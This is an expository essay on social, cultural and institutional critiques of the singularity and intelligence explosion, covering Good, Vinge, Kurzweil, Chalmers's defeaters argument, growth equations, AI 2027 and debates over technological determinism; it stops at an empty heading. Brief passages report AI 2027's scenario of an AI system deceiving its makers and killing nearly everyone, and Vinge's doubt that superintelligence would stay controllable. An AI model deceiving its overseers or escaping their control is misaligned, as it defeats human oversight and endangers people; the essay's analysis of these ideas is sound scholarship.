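# Social, Cultural and Institutional Critiques of the Singularity and the Intelligence Explosion

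## What singularity theories claim and what their social critics dispute

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The most discussed route to it is an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in machine intelligence. This rise comes from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvement. If this loop runs far enough, it produces superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field.

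Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea of the singularity, and for decades academic philosophers and AI researchers mostly ignored it. It now has many critics, some of whom doubt that machines can think at all. Others, from sociology, history, economics, philosophy and computer science, ask who pays for AI, who decides what it should do, and how long people take to change their work around it. "The singularity" refers to several theories, so judging these social objections requires knowing which theory they address.

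### Three theories under one name

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. They did not, but his argument doesn't depend on the date, so the failed forecast doesn't refute it. The argument requires only that a machine can design machines better than its makers can, and that greater design ability keeps producing better designs.

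The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's loop but focused on a limit to prediction. He argued that once minds greater than human ones drive events, people must discard their existing models and "a new reality rules". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had noticed this first, because their extrapolations kept running into something they could not imagine. He listed several routes to the event, including computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also included a condition that many quotations of Good omit, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell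 us how to keep it under control", and he doubted that it would be.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded companies in character and speech recognition, argued from a historical trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). His law has three parts. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the methods for the next, so progress speeds up. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of growth itself grows. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, and another takes over. For evidence, he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil expected growth rates to stay finite, and he thought the change would look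 like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their own minds. He also rejected Vinge's limit, arguing that people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

Singularity theories thus involve a feedback loop, a limit to prediction and a trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, himself an advocate of the feedback loop, made this distinction on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He observed that the three ideas support one another in modest form but conflict in strong form. Extending today's computing curve to 2099 means predicting a world that, on Vinge's view, nobody can predict. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts Good's feedback loop.

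The difference also matters for criticism, because if computing stopped getting cheaper, that would weaken Kurzweil's law but might not affect Good's loop. People still blur the two ideas in public. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that people are now living in the singularity, which he described as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Kurzweil makes the same kind of claim, and a person could believe it while thinking Good was wrong.

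### Chalmers's argument and its condition

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the loop so that an opponent could see exactly which step to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

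1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, far slower than most advocates expect. He chose these loose dates so that the argument would not depend on a particular timetable.

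He gives two arguments for the opening premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers, who have foresight, should do it faster. The step to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not an extendible method. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. He thinks learning algorithms are extendible.

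The step to AI++ is Good's loop, and it rests on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this a proportionality thesis and regards it as the most promising place to attack the argument. He also shows that the argument still works if we replace "intelligence" with any capacity, such as programming, as long as more of it brings proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. But we can then draw conclusions about science, persuasion or government from an explosion in programming only if those abilities rise along with programming, and Chalmers leaves open whether they do.

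Every line of Chalmers's argument ends with the condition that there are no defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters would be social. Governments might ban the research, cut off its money or stop it by force. People might lose the wish to build such machines as the prospect came closer. A world war might wreck the industries involved. Chalmers also mentions shortages of energy, money and "other social resources", though he expects these resources to suffice for many generations of machines. The machines themselves could also be defeaters if they declined to build successors or prevented others from doing so.

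Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that the condition amounts to "absent anything that may get in the way". The published definition of a defeater is narrower. If machines hit diminishing returns, that makes a premise false rather than counting as a defeater. Chalmers recognized that a looser definition would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

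In a footnote, Chalmers concedes "a blurry line" between circumstances that prevent a capacity from being exercised and those that mean it was never there. A machine might be able to design its successor only while factories supply chips, investors supply money and engineers run the experiments. If the investors leave, it is unclear whether they have blocked the machine's capacity or whether the capacity was never the machine's own. Chalmers says the answer makes little difference to his purposes, but it matters a great deal to the social critics, many of whom hold that the ability to improve AI belongs to the whole arrangement of machines, factories, investors and engineers.

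The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out that superintelligence is only as likely as the absence of defeaters, so assessing the argument requires estimating what societies will do. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning unwillingness or deliberate prevention. Most singularity theorists expect competition to overcome them. Vinge held that banning such machines merely ensures that somebody else gets them first. Kurzweil wrote that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop the process. When Chalmers raised the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not block AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, compared the difficulty of resisting these market forces with the slow progress of climate change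 talks.

These are reasonable guesses about incentives, but there is little evidence for them. Kurzweil's main example is the market for speech-recognition software, where his own firm could not give away a version two generations old. Critics see such passages as examples of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society mainly adapts.

### The loop as an equation

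The disagreement over the loop comes down largely to one number. Let I stand for the level of machine intelligence on some scale, and write

dI/dt = k·I^p

The left side is the speed at which intelligence rises. The constant k sets the overall pace and covers factors that do not depend on I, such as a fixed budget or supply of chips. The exponent p determines how strongly a gain in intelligence affects the speed of further gains. Doubling I multiplies that speed by 2^p.

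When p = 1, systems that are twice as intelligent improve twice as fast, so intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. When p is below 1, intelligence rises by a shrinking percentage each year, because improvements get harder faster than the systems get better at finding them. When p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

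If p = 2, k = 1 and the starting level is 1, dividing both sides by I² and integrating gives I = 1/(1 − t). The level reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many occur before t = 1.

| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
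| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) said he was surprised that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity. His general solution shows that any exponent above 1 eventually produces one. With k = 1 and the same starting level, the singularity occurs at t = 10 for an exponent of p = 1.1 and at t = 100 for p = 1.01.

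An earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), suggests why p might be as high as 2. If each unit of new knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor, and human researchers add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades. If the only change is that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed V obeys dV/dt = V², which is the case in the right-hand column. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 1996 in terms of doublings. Computing speed doubles after two years of work, and once computers do the work, the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on, approaching a limit four years from the start.

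Singularity theories need not claim that intelligence will become infinite. Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise far beyond the human level, from an "intelligence singularity", infinite intelligence in finite time, and thinks the laws of physics probably rule out the latter. A contributor to a collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity* objected that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that the world always contains such a term.

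Adding friction to the model does not necessarily prevent an explosion. If we subtract a drag equal to half the current level from the p = 2 case, so that dI/dt = I² − 0.5·I, intelligence still goes to infinity, at about t = 1.39 instead of t = 1. To prevent this, the drag has to grow faster than the loop does. If it grows with the cube of the level, as in dI/dt = I² − 0.001·I³, intelligence levels off, but at a thousand times its starting point, which most people would still call an explosion. Critics who point to friction in society therefore need to explain whether it increases as the machines improve, and how steeply.

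Defenders of the intelligence explosion need to explain why gains in intelligence would not shrink from one generation of machines to the next. Chalmers gives an example in which they do: a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, so that intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started. He replies that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on design. Turing helped to create the computer, he says, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance. Turing also had colleagues, funding and the urgency of war, however, which weakens the example. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible, an objection that does not depend on sociology. Yudkowsky, in a paper on the returns to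 what he calls cognitive reinvestment, describes the economics of the self-improvement loop as an open problem.

A value for p also means little unless one specifies what the variable I measures. Chalmers admits that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version. In Moravec's equations, the same history under human researchers is a straight line if one plots knowledge and an exponential if one plots speed.

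Besides the machine itself, p reflects how fast good ideas run out and how long experiments have to wait for hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop into AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that improves chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. An explosion in software alone would have to run on roughly the chips that already exist.

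### AI 2027

The best-known recent version of the theory is *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research.

AI 2027 puts numbers on the software loop and assumes that the loop will outrun the bottlenecks in research. An early system makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster. By the spring of 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a system that codes better than any human, but algorithmic progress is only about four times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone, because coding is not the only limit on research. That autumn, a successor that is better than people at AI research as a whole makes progress about fifty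 times as fast, and computing power for experiments is now the main limit. Superintelligence arrives at the end of the year.

Governments and firms are present throughout. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and China concentrates its computing power in a single national project. The White House considers taking over OpenBrain, settles for closer supervision, and worries about losing its lead. When evidence emerges that the newest system may be deceiving its makers, a small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending it carries on, and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other it slows down, shuts off the suspect system and builds safer ones. The second ending is a temporary defeater in Chalmers's sense. The politics consists mostly of a race between two states and a decision by a handful of people. Courts, professions,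 trade unions and the public react to events but rarely influence them, which is much of what the social critics dislike about the genre.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the events of 2025 with its scenario, AI 2027. Measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the 33 months between publication and the end of 2027 would become about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029. This estimate is rough because the scenario does not move at a constant speed, and the authors had said at the outset that their own median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's. More importantly, AI contributes little to AI research in the scenario's account of 2025, so the comparison tests a trend, as Kurzweil's data do, and provides little evidence about whether AI can speed up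 its own development.

### Four claims inside the social critique

Critics who object on social grounds tend to make four claims together, each about a different part of the theory.

One objection to the proportionality thesis is that intelligence is social. People solve hard problems with language, tools and knowledge that others built up, usually as members of a group. If so, Good was wrong to compare his machine with individual people. No single engineer designs a modern chip, so a machine could surpass every individual without surpassing the groups that design chips. Someone who accepts this can still expect an explosion, since AI systems can read the same libraries and also work in groups, as the 200,000 copies at OpenBrain do.

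Critics also say that AI research depends on people, who supply or withhold the electricity, factories, experiments, investment and permission it needs. They dispute p and k, as well as Moravec's assumption that humans drop out of the work entirely. AI companies have begun to measure whether humans are dropping out. This criticism does not depend on the social view of intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence is a property of single brains or machines can also accept that a brilliant machine will spend most of its time waiting for factory production.

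Critics can grant that superintelligent machines will be built and still argue that their effects depend on institutions. Chalmers concludes only that AI++ will exist. The further claim that it would transform the rest of the world depends on hospitals, courts, firms and ministries, each of which has rules about who may do what. Vinge thought that technical progress without superhuman minds would bring riches that society "never properly absorbed". One can consistently believe that the loop of self-improvement could run its course inside a laboratory within a year and that medicine would take decades to catch up. Believers in the explosion answer that a capable enough system could bypass slow institutions or persuade the people who run them.

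The last claim is that the theory is itself a cultural product with effects of its own. Kurzweil called freeing the mind from its biological limits "an essential spiritual quest", but insisted that his forecasts rested on economics and not on that quest. Yudkowsky complained of people who dismiss the whole subject as "geek religion". His complaint is fair, because the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Someone can think both that the singularity borrows its shape from older stories about the end of the world and that it is coming. A forecast can also help bring about what it describes. The officers at West Point reasoned that because others would build AI+, their own government would not stand in its way. If enough governments and investors reason like that, their belief in the explosion will lead them to provide the money, chips and permission that the loop needs. Critics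 who are right about the story's influence would then have a reason to think the explosion more likely.

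## Technological determinism and whether singularity theories assume it

The West Point officers who told Chalmers that their government could not risk blocking AI+ assumed the technology would arrive and asked only how their own side should respond. Critics call this technological determinism, a label that covers several claims, some of them plausible. Singularity theorists differ in which of these claims they make, yet some critics treat the label itself as a refutation.

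### What determinism claims

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes strong from weak technological determinism. Strong determinism is the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. Weak determinism is the view that society also influences technology, but that technical momentum has more influence. A single clear case of a society redirecting a technology would refute the strong view, whereas testing the weak view requires comparing many cases because it is a claim about degree. The philosopher MacIntyre (2015) divides determinism into an "inexorability thesis" and an "autonomy thesis", neither of which implies the other, and argues that both are plausible.

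Critics often confuse determinism with reductionism, which explains a whole process by one quantity, such as computing power or intelligence. Someone can be a reductionist without being a determinist, for example by believing that computing power alone decides how good AI systems are, but that parliaments and investors decide how much of it anyone gets. A historian who lists a hundred causes of industrialisation, from coal to patent law, and thinks that together they left only one possible outcome is a determinist but not a reductionist. Different evidence counts against each view. If data and good management matter as much as chips, the reductionist is wrong but the determinist may still be right. Equations of self-improvement such as dI/dt = k·I^p are reductionist by design, since they represent a civilisation's whole ability to do AI research with one variable and two constants. They become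 determinist only if we also assume that k and p stay the same whatever people do.

*Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, examines the idea that technology drives its own development. Earlier writers had described technology almost as an actor. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people serve as cogs, and Jacques Ellul of *la technique*, the pursuit of efficiency, to which people give way under pressure. Winner asked what in ordinary life makes such language seem true. His answer included two explanations that do not require a machine with a will. One is reverse adaptation, his term for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they already have. The other is drift, in which people introduce one technology after another without foreseeing the results, so nobody directs the overall course.

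In Good's loop, by contrast, the autonomy is literal, because the machine takes over the design work once it exists. Until then, people make every decision about AI research, and the history of older technologies is some guide to how they decide. It is a much weaker guide to what happens afterwards, because no earlier technology could design its own successor.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, complained in an article of 2015 that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a critic's term, to dismiss claims they disliked. He proposed to use it for any view that puts more than the usual weight on technology's independence or on its power to shape society, and he sorted these views into a family. He went through the main ones again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and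 produces a podcast:

- *Technological politics* is the idea that people build political aims into objects. Planners gave Paris straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly.
- *Technological momentum* is the inertia that a system gains as people sink money into it. Once a city has spread out to suit cars, its inhabitants find it hard to create a dense centre for pedestrians.
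- *Unintended consequences*, a theme he takes from Winner, leave history to be buffeted about by side effects, so that neither choice nor structure determines where it goes.
- *Military–economic adaptationism* is his own theory, in which competition between societies pushes all of them onto similar technological paths.

Sociologists who criticise the singularity could accept most of this list, since anyone who thinks planners put their politics into boulevards already thinks people shape technology. The dispute is about the last item and the stronger claim that technology would follow its path even without competition.

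### The bicycle and the case for social shaping

Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell in a department that belonged to the opposing tradition, where he learned that determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar held. That tradition took much of its method from Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), which applied a rule from the sociology of science to machines. David Bloor had argued that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. A historian should therefore use the same sorts of cause to explain why physicists came to believe in X-rays, which exist, and why some believed in N-rays, which don't. Pinch and Bijker argued that a historian who says one design won because it worked better has assumed what needs explaining, since people first had to agree on what "working" meant.

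Their main example is the bicycle. The standard bicycle of the 1870s was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose pedals turned a very large front wheel directly. A larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals, but it also meant a fall from a greater height.

The historian first identifies the relevant social groups, each made up of people who give the object the same meaning. For the Ordinary bicycle, these groups included producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling, according to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*.

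The next step is to show interpretive flexibility, meaning that the groups saw the same object differently. Young men liked the Ordinary partly because it was dangerous and let them show off. Women and older men considered it unsafe transport because of its height. Inventors therefore had different problems to solve. Builders designing for racing men enlarged the front wheel, while those designing for women and older men shrank it, moved the saddle back or drove the rear wheel with a chain.

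Disagreement ends in closure, when the groups come to treat one design as the obvious one. Pinch and Bijker describe two ways of reaching it. In rhetorical closure, somebody declares the problem solved, as makers did when they advertised the safety of their machines. The other way is to redefine the problem, as happened with the air tyre. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. According to a summary entitled *The Social Construction*, few people liked it at first. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. But they did care about speed, and they adopted the tyre when it turned out to be faster. By 1898 a low machine with a diamond frame and air tyres was "the bicycle", and people no longer thought of its features as choices.

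This is good evidence that technical merit does not determine which design wins before people have decided what they want from a machine. It is weaker evidence that the outcome could have been different. History ran only once, so Pinch and Bijker could not check whether other groups would have settled on another bicycle, or on none. The tyre episode even counts against a strong reading of their thesis. People chose speed as the test, but Dunlop's tyre was faster whatever anybody thought of it, and a racer who refused it lost.

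Other scholars of technology found the method too narrow. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, observed that Pinch and Bijker had promised to connect closure with the wider society but did not do so. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, drew on organisational sociology and political economy to account for the structures that give some groups more influence than others. Winner objected in a 1993 essay that the approach leaves out people whom nobody consulted and explains little about what a technology does to society once it exists. These gaps matter for AI because a few firms and governments control most of the money and hardware.

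### Kurzweil's law and Popper's objection

Among singularity theorists, Kurzweil best fits the description of a determinist. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that in an evolutionary process "order increases exponentially", and gave the improvement of computer chips as an example. His law covers both biology and semiconductors, and doesn't mention governments, firms or trade unions. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) takes him to claim that the trend makes the Singularity "not just likely but inevitable". He is also a reductionist, since his main evidence is a single quantity, computer speed per dollar.

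The philosopher Karl Popper had attacked laws of this kind decades earlier, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His targets were Marxists and others who claimed to know where history was heading. One of his arguments was that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in future, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it.

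Kurzweil can partly avoid this argument. He forecasts the cost of computing without saying which discovery will lower it. People can sometimes forecast a rate without foreseeing the events behind it, as insurers do when they forecast death rates without predicting individual deaths.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is harder to answer. A law holds always and everywhere, while a trend holds for a particular period and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. A population can grow for centuries and then stop growing within a decade. Anyone who bases a forecast on a trend has to say which conditions sustain it and give reasons to think they will continue.

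Kurzweil names one condition in his remark about repealing capitalism. He meant it to show how secure the trend is, but he also concedes that the trend depends on an institution. *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation*, an article in Mises Wire, takes the condition literally and argues that the repeal is "well underway". Even if one rejects the article's politics, the condition makes Kurzweil's law a conditional forecast. The condition may well continue to hold, since his curve continued through two world wars and the Depression. Still, all his data come from industrial economies in which firms and armies wanted faster calculation, so they can't show what would happen if those buyers stopped paying.

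### The conditional arguments

Vinge sounds just as certain. If the Singularity can happen, he wrote, "it will". But his reason is social. He called it "an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology". He compared it to an avalanche that people set off, and said that as "the initiators" they are free to set the initial conditions even if they can't stop the slide. He suggested that researchers use this freedom to work on combinations of people and computers, for instance by letting mixed teams enter chess tournaments, though he was not sure this route was safer. If he was wrong about the Singularity, he expected hardware improvement to level off early in the new century because nobody had managed to automate the design work. Vinge is a determinist about human rivalry more than about machines, since he assumes, with little argument,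 that competition will always be strong enough to bring the Singularity about.

Good's argument is conditional. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines, but he was much less sure that anyone would build the first one. A sociologist can fairly object that the argument lacks a premise, because somebody still has to build the successor that a machine designs. But this omission does not show that Good thought technology develops by its own logic.

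Chalmers qualifies his premise with the words "absent defeaters", so calling his argument determinist misreads its logic. He does, however, treat the technical process as the default and society only as something that may interrupt it, which is close to weak determinism. This is harmless as a way of setting out an argument, just as physicists can say that a body keeps moving unless a force acts on it without implying that forces are rare. It becomes misleading when people quote the conclusion as a forecast and leave out the condition. Also, while a government that stops AI would count as a defeater, the argument has no obvious place for one that funds a different kind of AI.

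Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public, is a determinist about which capabilities people will eventually have, but not about the order in which they will get them. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will in time obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. But he also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, and this advice would be pointless if the order were fixed. Dafoe's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Dafoe supports the idea but thinks it is hard to carry out, because someone has to find two viable paths at a moment when intervention would make a difference, and then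 foresee where each one leads.

The charge fits *AI 2027* badly, because its plot turns on rivalry between states and on a committee's decision. Jedlička, who accuses other AI scenarios of determinism, cites it as one that does work out a conflict between states. The charge still applies in part, because superintelligence arrives whatever the committee decides. Politics also has limited influence in a podcast episode that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) presented, where it affects the timing much more than the outcome. The guest discusses how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down, yet in the slowed-down future only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

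### An open determinist position

Strong determinism still has advocates. Writing for the company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state in *The future of AI is already written* that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed". They discuss the automation of all jobs rather than Good's loop, but they give the fullest recent defence of the premise that critics attribute to singularity theorists in general.

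Their evidence is that inventions tend to arrive as soon as their prerequisites exist, whoever is working on them. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed jet engines separately in the 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The authors estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They also compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who conquered them. The two peoples had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, money, tax officials, hereditary nobles and professional armies.

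Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but weaker evidence about whole societies. Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry, lived under patent law and hoped to sell the same metal to similar industries, so such cases don't show what a society with other aims would have invented. The Aztec comparison does involve different societies, but it only covers broad categories such as "currency" or "army". People can use the same invention very differently. Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small clay figures, yet nobody there seems to have built carts, probably because there were no suitable animals to pull them.

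In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people can develop some technologies before others and so influence what follows. Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, grants that humanity is not yet a very coordinated agent, but objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that it will become one. A civilisation that could act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it would be more reassuring if there were signs that humanity will become coordinated before the machines are built.

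Some critics also object on moral grounds that talk of inevitability excuses the people who build the technology. Mechanize is a good example, since its essay on inevitability ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. But a convenient belief can still be true, and Dafoe gives a reason to think this one is partly true.

### Competition as a mechanism

Historians who oppose determinism often say that a new technology only opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe accepts the metaphor and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, every society is at first free to adopt a technology or ignore it. Then one society uses it in a way that increases its wealth or military strength. The others can copy that society, keep their old ways and gradually lose resources to it, or lose a war. Eventually, most of the remaining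 societies use the technology.

People make every choice in this story. Anyone who studied a single decision closely would find, as Pinch and Bijker did, groups with different ideas and real alternatives, but someone who looked only at the survivors centuries later would see a technology that seemed to spread by its own logic. Dafoe thinks this explains why scholars who study events at close range tend to reach constructivist conclusions and those who study long periods tend to reach determinist ones. He compares the first group to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water rises and falls with the Moon. The colleague can't offer a mechanism, but the pattern is real. In technology, such patterns include the steady shrinking of transistors and the long rise in transport speeds.

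A simple calculation shows how competition can override a majority. Suppose that adopters start with 1 per cent of the world's resources and that their resources grow by a factor of 1 + s each year relative to everyone else's. They will hold half of the total when (1 + s)^t = 99, even if no non-adopter changes their mind. That takes about 232 years if s is 2 per cent, and about 25 if s is 20 per cent. An advantage of 2 per cent therefore leaves two centuries in which a treaty, a tax or a change of government could alter the result, so the mechanism is strong only if the advantage is large and takes effect quickly.

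Societies seldom wait to be beaten before they adapt. Governments imagine the next war and prepare for it, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term he borrows from the history of aviation. It makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a government responding to a real threat may behave exactly like one whose leaders merely believe in military greatness or free markets. Dafoe acknowledges this methodological problem.

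The mechanism works only when rivals can take advantage of a society's restraint, and it weakens when a sea or a strong defence protects that society. Dafoe also thinks that military competition in general has declined in the modern era. He places selection by the environment above military competition, since a society can defeat all its neighbours and still exhaust its land. The philosopher Bertram had proposed a similar theory within Marxism in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*. Like Dafoe, he claimed only that better technology makes a society more likely to survive.

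A study summarised by PoliSciData, a site about political science research, gives some statistical support to Dafoe's view that rivalry speeds adoption. It found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states, and that changes in the spread of power come before changes in the rate of adoption. This also counts against Vinge, because it means that the pressure to adopt rises and falls with how power is spread among states.

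### Guns, grids and nuclear weapons

Dafoe's own test case is firearms in Japan. Japanese armies used them heavily in the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, then brought the gunmakers under central control and, according to Dafoe, paid them not to make guns until the country had lost the technology. That is overstated, because gunsmiths still made matchlocks in small numbers and lords kept guns in their armouries. But Japan did largely stop developing firearms for about two centuries, and it preserved a social order with the samurai at the top. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded that Japan open to trade. By 1868 the shogunate had fallen, and a new government was rapidly importing Western industry and arms.

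The case fits Dafoe's theory, including its limits. The sea protected Japan until steamships could carry heavy guns across it, and after that Japan no longer had a choice. The case shows equally well how much freedom the theory allows. Institutions decided what happened to firearms in Japan for about two hundred years, and most people who want a restraint on superintelligence would be satisfied if it lasted that long.

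Economic pressure can have a similar effect without an invasion. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, Dafoe describes how Britain kept small local electricity systems, which suited its political traditions, until they became too expensive and the country adopted a national grid. He dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already set up the board that built the grid, after the First World War exposed the weakness of the local systems. This doesn't harm his argument, because war and cost still both favoured a national grid.

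Barnett and colleagues propose a harder test. They say restraint is easy when a technology has substitutes. Americans could nearly end nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Human cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation without it proves little. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have no substitute and give an immediate advantage, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

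The record of nuclear weapons is more mixed than this suggests. No great power that built them has given them up, as Dafoe's mechanism would predict. Yet only nine states have them, although many others have the industry and the scientists to make them, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Alliances, inspections and a treaty helped keep the number low. So did competition itself, since states that already had the bomb gained by keeping it from others. The case therefore supports the prediction that someone will build a decisive technology, but not the stronger claim that everyone must.

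In another of their examples, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years as people spread the software over the internet. AI resembles both cases in some ways. A trained model is software, which a thief can copy, while the chips and power stations needed to train one are large and easier to monitor.

Explanations based on competitive advantage can also become circular, when people infer the size of a technology's advantage from whether it was restrained. The theory yields a prediction only if someone estimates the advantage beforehand. Most governments and firms now expect AI's advantage to be very large, so on this theory restraint will be harder than it was with cloning.

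Competition gives singularity theorists a reason why people who would prefer not to build superintelligence might build it anyway, which Kurzweil's law does not. But it does not fully support their conclusion, because competition favours technologies that strengthen whoever uses them, and a state that loses control of its AI has not become stronger. Rivals would race to build an AI they could not control only if they underestimated the danger or feared the other side's AI more than their own.

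Dafoe's mechanism is also difficult to apply to the race in *AI 2027*, which lasts less than three years. The mechanism explains patterns over decades and centuries, during which some societies prosper and others fail. No society declines within three years for lack of a technology, so almost all of the pressure has to come from what officials believe about a rival's progress and about what AI will do for whoever gets it first. Over so short a period, it matters a great deal which groups interpret the evidence and whose interpretation prevails, which is what Pinch and Bijker set out to study.

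## Intelligence as a product of culture and groups

Other critics argue that improving a single mind could not set off an intelligence explosion, even with willing governments and unlimited money, because most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads.

These critics start from cumulative culture, the knowledge that builds up over generations so individuals don't have to rediscover it. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people knew how to survive. They ate nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, but probably skipped the steps that make it safe. Intelligence was little help, because a clever person can't work out in a few weeks what a people learned over many generations.

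Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Human problem-solving power lies largely in cumulative culture, tools and organisations.
2. What a single mind can do therefore depends on its surroundings.
3. So improving one mind does not produce an explosion.

### Chollet's essay

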